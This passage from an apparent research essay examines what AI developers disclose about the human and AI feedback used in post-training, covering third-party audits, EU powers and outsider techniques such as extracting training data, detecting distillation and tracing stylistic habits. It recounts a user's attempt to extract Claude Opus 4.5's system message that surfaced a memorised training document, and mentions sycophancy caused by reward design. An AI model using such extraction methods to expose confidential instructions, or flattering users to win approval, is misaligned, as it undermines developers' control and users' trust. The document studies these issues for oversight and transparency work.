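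Checking the figures is harder than dating them. Anthropic gave a precise figure for how often a reward had depended on Opus 4.6's reasoning, but within two months the figure turned out not to account for a second error. A company with a complicated pipeline could reasonably publish a range, such as 50–75%, and explain how it reached that range.

### What outsiders would do with the information

Casper and colleagues think RLHF calls for special caution because it trains a model to win human approval, so its failures tend to be hard for people to notice. An outside tester may enjoy a flattering answer as much as users did in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had announced the new reward based on thumbs-ups, testers would have had a good idea of what to look for.

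A team traced sycophancy in Olmo 3 to one part of its preference data by retraining the model on each part separately. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-4o, and an announcement or a set of counts and percentages wouldn't make it possible. The argument from reproducible research therefore supports releasing the data itself, which is the kind of disclosure with the greatest downside for a developer. Casper and colleagues make the more modest argument that without some disclosure, outsiders can't judge whether RLHF is a workable route to safe models or track progress on its known problems.

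Workers and users also have an interest in disclosure. Casper and colleagues write that researchers should not choose raters simply because they are available or cheap, and that influence over the resulting models should be fairly distributed among communities. Outsiders can't check whether developers do either without knowing who the raters are. The Commission thinks users may benefit from knowing whether a company trains on data from its own products, because this could help them avoid being locked in to one supplier.

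The Commission also expects companies that build products on a model to use the summaries to judge how diverse its data are. A bank that wants to answer customers in Portuguese might ask whether any Portuguese speakers had rated the model's replies. A sentence about the raters' languages would help the bank choose which models to test first, since it can't test every model on the market, though it would probably learn more from testing a model on its own customers' questions.

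### Which proposals developers have taken up

The 2023 list by Casper and colleagues has 11 items, and developers have done most about the ones that concern the finished model. System cards now report extensive tests of dangerous capabilities, as Casper and colleagues recommended. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and outside evaluators review some of them.

Developers have disclosed much less about the people and models that judge responses. Casper and colleagues asked for the formula used to train the reward model, an explanation of how it handles disagreement between raters, and the results of tests on the reward model, including deliberate attempts to fool it. Meta published its formula for Llama 2, but the training sections for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro contain none of the three. In 2022, OpenAI explained how it screened its contractors and how often they agreed, but in the 2025 transparency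 index, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all earned no points for disclosures about such workers.

Casper and colleagues also cite a 2022 proposal that developers regularly report on the components of the reward. OpenAI's second post about the sycophantic update comes close to such a report, but OpenAI published it only in response to a public failure.

The difference is not very surprising, because a good test result advertises the model and even a bad one can show that the company was careful, while details about raters mostly invite more questions. It is hard to say whether the 2023 list caused any of the changes, because governments and the companies' own safety policies also called for similar tests.

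### Which details are really sensitive

The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for some of the six questions that a full account would answer than for others. The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each kind of detail would be to other people.

| Detail | Value to a competitor | Value to an attacker | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of judge, with broad shares | Low: a hint about where to spend | Low | Some: may confirm the use of users' data |
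| Instructions to raters | Medium | Medium on dangerous subjects, otherwise low | Some: may show control over workers |
| Prompts | High: ready to train on | High: show which attacks the model has practised against | High: may contain private or copyrighted text |
| Number of judgements | Low: helps estimate a budget | Low, unless broken down by subject | Low |
| Exact weights and reward code | High | High: may show what the graders miss | Low |
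| Model version and date | None | None | Low |

Disclosing how many comparisons a developer collected gives competitors little help. Meta's Llama 2 paper reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million to collect at Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 per human label. A competitor that knows the number still has to pay for its own comparisons. But if Zhipu released the 10,000 software tasks it used for GLM-5, anyone could start training on them immediately.

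Disclosing broad shares, such as "more than half", seems similarly safe. Dubois, who helps lead post-training at OpenAI, has said publicly that the company optimised o3 mainly for verifiable rewards. OpenAI evidently didn't regard this as a secret, and giving a broad share as well would have revealed little more.

Instructions to raters are a harder case. Those about tone or formatting would tell a competitor little that it couldn't learn from the model's answers, but those for grading answers about viruses might show exactly which answers the developer considers acceptable. However, developers already publish long behaviour documents on many of the same subjects, and they could publish the instructions without the dangerous passages.

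A developer might object that individually harmless details become revealing when combined. For example, counts for each source, subject and model version would show how the company had shifted its budget over several years. That is a fair objection to publishing counts this detailed, but a single set of broad ranges for each major release would avoid most of the problem.

### Showing reviewers what the public can't see

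Casper and colleagues suggest that developers privately disclose to auditors the details that are too sensitive to publish. An auditor could read the reward code and then publish a short answer to a specific question, such as whether any grader had access to the model's reasoning.

There is some evidence that this works. In 2025, METR's questions about unpublished drafts helped Anthropic discover that its staff had misunderstood one another about graders and reasoning. When METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

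METR then tried a similar arrangement with several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the redaction mattered a great deal to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project unannounced, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and dropped out.

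METR writes that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings.

In METR's most thorough review so far, a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team examined internal performance results, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

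METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

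Readers of such a report have to trust the reviewer's judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the tests. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have little basis for choosing a figure within that range.

Confidential access still let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. After reading the private version of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to argue from the public report alone.

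METR's assessment was about the speed of research, but the same method would work well for feedback, because many of the useful answers are short. A statement such as "AI judges supplied more than half of the preference labels" reveals no prompts or code, and a reviewer could check it against the company's records.

### Who pays the reviewers, and who edits them

Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and has hired the consultancy Accenture to provide more evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators will be able to observe models during training. That could include seeing who or what judges the models' answers. But there are no standards yet for what information such evaluators should get or how they should report what they find.

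Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Control over publication is harder to settle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry information to another. A third person told Reuters that the secrets the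 companies value most can overlap with the information a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. Reward code is probably an example of this overlap.

### The auditors due by 31 December

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

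The auditors' task is to monitor the safety of the companies' models. It is unclear from that wording whether the task covers training data. An auditor could reasonably ask about rewards, since they can teach a model to flatter people or cheat. A company could reply that the auditor's job is to test the finished model. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, and those standards may settle the question. Even if auditors examine feedback, the public will learn about it only if the auditors can publish their findings.

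The EU can compel developers to give it confidential access. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office has been able since August to demand technical documentation, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to source code. An inspector could argue that source code includes the code that calculates a training reward, although a developer might answer that it covers only the code that runs the model. The office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and says that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models.

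## What outsiders can infer from the models themselves

Anyone can question a chatbot, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model and read its probabilities. Researchers have used both kinds of access to look for traces of post-training. They have recovered training examples, worked out which models learned from which, and linked some stylistic habits to raters' preferences. None of their methods measures the mix of feedback a developer used, and the mathematics of training suggests that better methods of the same kind would not either.

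### Training examples that open models repeat

Language models memorise parts of their training text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this includes post-training data. Chatbots separate the turns of a conversation with special markers, which developers usually introduce only in post-training. An open model given only the marker that opens a user's turn tends to write a question like those in its post-training data, followed by an answer.

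The team generated a million texts this way with OLMo 2 13B, an Ai2 model with public training data, and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic question, the correct option and the explanation, but changed the incorrect options. A letter-by-letter comparison scored the match at 0.70, well below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9, while a comparison of meaning scored it at 0.99. The team estimates that letter matching finds at most a tenth of the training data the model reproduces. That estimate depends on a threshold for similar meaning that the team chose by hand, and two school exercises can resemble each other without memorisation.

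A smaller OLMo 2 model fine-tuned on about 930,000 extracted examples did roughly as well in most tests as one fine-tuned on the original data, but it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with 66% for the other model.

Barbero and colleagues also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, could repeat some of its training questions word for word. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to reproduce the questions. Training had made the model about a million times more likely to produce some questions, raising their probability from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

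Extraction can therefore reveal some of the prompts a developer used, which partly answers one of the six questions for a full account of feedback. It reveals little about the judges, because a recovered example doesn't show who wrote it, who approved it or what score it received. The researchers could confirm their matches only because the training data were public. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5, they could report that the outputs looked like post-training examples, but they had nothing to compare them with. The method also doesn't transfer directly to closed models, because the developer controls the markers.

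### The "soul document"

In late 2025, a user recovered a long training document from a closed model. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss was trying to extract the system message of Claude Opus 4.5, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, when the model produced a section called "soul_overview". Weiss regenerated the response ten times and saw only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. This consistency suggested that the model had not invented the section, as Weiss had seen Claude models do with parts of their system messages. The full document ran to about 14,000 tokens and described Claude's values.

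Ten nearly identical responses are good evidence that a model has memorised something, since an invented passage would normally vary more. They don't show where the text came from or what the developer did with it, so outsiders needed a statement from Anthropic to learn that. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher on the company's technical staff, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" that Anthropic had used to train the model.

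"Based on" does not confirm every sentence in the recovered text. In January 2026 Anthropic published Claude's constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at more than 35,000 tokens, at least two and a half times that of the recovered text. Anthropic may have expanded the document in between, or Weiss may have recovered only part of it. A sentence that appears only in the recovered text could therefore come from an earlier draft or be a mistake by the model.

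Outsiders also could not tell from the recovered text whether or how Anthropic used the document in feedback. A model might memorise a document by training directly on it, whether or not an AI judge also used it to score answers. Lawfare later described Anthropic as using the constitution in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The episode itself established that Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a long statement of values before the public knew it existed.

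### Why a model's account of its own training is weak evidence

Asking a model who rated its answers is probably unreliable, since models often get even their own developer wrong. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer when identifying themselves, and that five of the 11 named OpenAI.

Training changes a model's weights to make some answers more likely, but it doesn't leave the model with a record of whether a contractor, a program or another model produced each score. When asked about its training, the model can draw on web pages about chatbots, answers its developer taught it to give, and its system message. A new Claude model might say that Anthropic trained it with RLHF and Constitutional AI because many articles describe older Claude models that way. The answer could be correct, but it would be second-hand evidence about the new model's training.

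The soul document was a different kind of evidence because Claude reproduced a text it had learned, and people could compare that text with a real document. Outsiders can't check a model's description of its training process in this way unless the developer publishes its records.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) counts how often a model wrongly presents itself as another one, such as Claude or GPT, as a possible sign that it learned from that model's outputs. This sign is ambiguous because people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and a model could pick up the name "ChatGPT" from them even if its developer never used ChatGPT to train it.

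### Working out which model taught another

There are better tests for distillation when researchers can read a model's probabilities. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and calculate, for each answer,

score = average log-probability per token in the later version − the same average in the earlier version

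A high score means the later version predicts that candidate teacher's writing much better than the earlier version did. The candidate with the highest scores is the most likely teacher.

The subtraction is essential because some models write text that is easy for any other model to predict. To test the method, the team trained small models on the outputs of known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. Each test had four candidate teachers. Without the subtraction, using only the later version of the model, the team picked the right teacher in 29% of cases when it was Llama 3.3 70B, and never when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. With the subtraction, the team picked correctly every time for all three. When the team applied the method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the best match among the candidates was DeepSeek R1.

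In these tests, the student copied the answers of one teacher in the last stage of training. Commercial pipelines are rarely this simple. Zhipu, for example, used several earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers. The method also needs a suitable earlier version of the student, preferably one that had not already learned from any of the candidate teachers.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, replace the earlier version with models they train themselves. They train some on the suspected teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, which shows what each kind of training produces. The test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag about one independent model in 50. So far they have tried it with only one teacher and one type of student, both small.

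With closed models, outsiders usually have only the text, which is enough to tell major chatbots apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that distinguished ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. But recognising a model's style doesn't show how the model acquired it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a model's "teacher", the model whose outputs it was trained on. They found that grammatical patterns worked better than shared words and phrases, which were unreliable even with a fixed list of candidates.

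Tracing a model's family is harder still. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 163 models by how often they produced each possible one-token reply, and assigned 59.5% of them to the right family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes methods based on output similarity as "not always reliable".

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the laboratory behind a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its accuracy was at most 35% for the eight other laboratories. The models usually mistook text from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, for Claude's, and text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

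Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason, which would fit Anthropic's accusation in February that Moonshot had copied Claude's abilities. But the resemblance is weak evidence of distillation, because Moonshot could have picked up Claude's style from text on the public web, or its raters might have liked similar prose. Even if Claude helped train Kimi K3, the resemblance would not show whether Claude wrote example answers or graded Kimi's own, and only grading would count as feedback.

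### What "delve" and "rather than" show about raters

Chatbots became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and a popular explanation is that human raters liked these words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this by having two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, from before and after post-training, continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the text generated before post-training and 51.4 times in the text generated after.

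They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these favoured words they contained. After excluding careless participants, they found that 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of the words. The preference is small but statistically clear, and reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency.

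Use of "nuanced" had risen more than that of any other word, yet in pairs where it appeared, people chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that readers now notice the word, as they do "delve". Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), reported a smaller experiment that found no significant preference for such words among participants in India. The paper also found no support for the idea that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English, since the overused words were not especially common in any variety of English it examined.

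These experiments show that human feedback could produce the habit, but not that it did so in a particular product, because Meta's actual raters did not take part and nobody gave the same pairs to an AI judge.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, compared both kinds of judge. They studied contrasts such as "rather than", which are about seven times as common in recent language technology papers as in papers from 2019. Using four public preference datasets, they calculated how a phrase's presence changed an answer's odds of winning, after adjusting for length. A figure above 1 means the phrase was associated with winning.

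| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people judged) | HelpSteer3 (people judged) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judged) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "not only … but" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

Adding "not only … but" to one of two otherwise evenly matched answers would give it about a 58% chance of winning, both with GPT-4 in UltraFeedback and with the people in HelpSteer2. A model that overuses the phrase could therefore have learned it from either kind of feedback. People favoured "rather than" more clearly than the AI judges did, so overuse of that phrase is slight evidence of human feedback. But the datasets contain different questions and answers, which may explain part of the difference.

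A phrase can also become more common without any new feedback. In UltraFeedback, models told to be honest used "rather than" somewhat more than models told to be helpful. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B write papers, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before. They conjecture that preference training caused the habit in commercial models, but they also cite another writer who blames verifiable rewards for a similar phrase.

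### Recovering rules from judgements

Researchers who have the judgements can try to work out what the judges were looking for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs Constitutional AI in reverse. It shows a language model pairs of answers with the winners marked and asks for rules that would explain the choices. It then groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each remaining rule predicts the choices. The rules that predict best become the recovered constitution.

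The team tests a constitution by giving it to an AI judge and checking whether the judge makes the same choices on new pairs. Ordinary human preferences make this test too easy, because the judge makes most of the same choices without a constitution. So the team also reversed every choice in a human-labelled dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one derived from 65 examples. In a repeat with 324 examples, the figures were 34% and 61%.

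The recovered rules clearly reflected real patterns in the raters' choices, but they failed to predict at least a third of those choices. Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy" and "non-unique" summary. If the longer answers in a dataset are also the more detailed ones, "prefer length" and "prefer detail" will predict the same winners, and no one can tell from the data which one the raters had in mind. The rules may also differ from the instructions the raters received. And the method needs preference data, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their current models.

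A public reward model is meant to predict the judges' choices, but its scores also depend on the language model it was built on. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) examined ten open reward models by scoring every possible one-token answer to questions about values, and found large differences between models trained for similar purposes. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the difference to the underlying language models. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

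The team then trained its own pairs of reward models on identical data with identical settings. The difference between Gemma and Llama shrank during training but remained after 77,000 preferences, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to bring the two close together on the values tested. In another developer's models, trained by a somewhat different method, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000. A reward model's scores therefore reflect both the judges' preferences and what the underlying model had already learned, so even an outsider with access to the reward model can't treat its scores as a record of the judges' preferences alone.

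### Why behaviour does not reveal the mix

Suppose an outsider had far better access than usual, with exact probabilities from a model both before and after reinforcement learning. In the standard mathematical description, training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model leads to

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. The total reward is r, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. It cancels out when the outsider compares two answers, a and b, to the same prompt:

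log(π(a)/π(b)) − log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/β

If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and the trained model gives answer a about 4.5 times as often as answer b, the left side is about 1.5. The reward for a was then 1.5 points higher if β is 1, or 3 points higher if β is 2. Outsiders rarely know β, and only differences in reward matter, as with a reward model's scores. At best, therefore, an outsider can recover the total reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt.

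The feedback mix is one step further back. Suppose the total combines a reward based on people's judgements with one from an AI judge:

r = w · r_human + (1 − w) · r_AI

where w is the weight on the human part. The outsider has found a gap of 1.5 between the two answers. It could have come from equal weights, with people's reward favouring a by 2 points and the AI judge favouring it by 1:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

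It could equally have come from a quarter weight on people, whose reward favoured a by 3 points:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

Both histories produce the same model. Testing more pairs of answers doesn't help, because each new pair adds one equation and two unknown gaps. After 1,000 pairs, the outsider has 1,000 equations and 2,001 unknowns (2,000 gaps and w).

Even with both reward models, an outsider could solve for w only if the two disagreed enough, and an AI judge trained on human labels should agree with people most of the time. If the human reward favours a by 2 points and the AI judge favours it by 1.9, the total must lie between 1.9 and 2 whatever the weights are. A total of 1.95 would imply equal weights, but a measurement error of 0.05 could make the weighting look all human or all AI. If the two rewards were identical, the total would be the same for every w.

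The formula describes real training imperfectly, because training has several stages and usually stops before reaching the ideal result. The formula can also produce a reward that was never used in training. Christian and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as a reward-trained version of any other. They calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model and found "Freedom" at the top and "Love" near the bottom, although nobody had made Llama by training Gemma.

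Outsiders can sometimes trace a strange habit to a particular source. Someone who knew about OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality, for example, might have connected it with the models' mentions of goblins. But how often a habit appears is a poor guide to how large a part its source played in training, since the goblins also spread to conversations where that reward had never applied.

The table applies to outsiders who have no internal records. For open-weight models, much depends on what else the developer has released.

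| What an outsider wants to know | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Which laboratory's model wrote a text | With confidence for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Weakly from the text alone |
| Whether post-training included a particular text | Weakly, unless the developer confirms it | With confidence if the training data are public, otherwise weakly |
| Whether the model learned from another model's outputs | Weakly, from similar style | With confidence in simple cases with an earlier version and the right candidate, otherwise weakly |
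| Whether post-training strengthened a habit | Weakly, by comparing releases | With confidence if the version from before post-training is public |
| Whether people or AI judges taught a habit | Not at all from the habit alone | Weakly, or with more confidence by retraining on public feedback data |
| The total reward | Not at all without probabilities from before and after training | Weakly, and only up to scale and a constant per prompt |
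| How many judgements the developer used | Not at all | Not at all from the weights |
| The shares of human and AI feedback in the reward | Not at all | Not at all from the weights |
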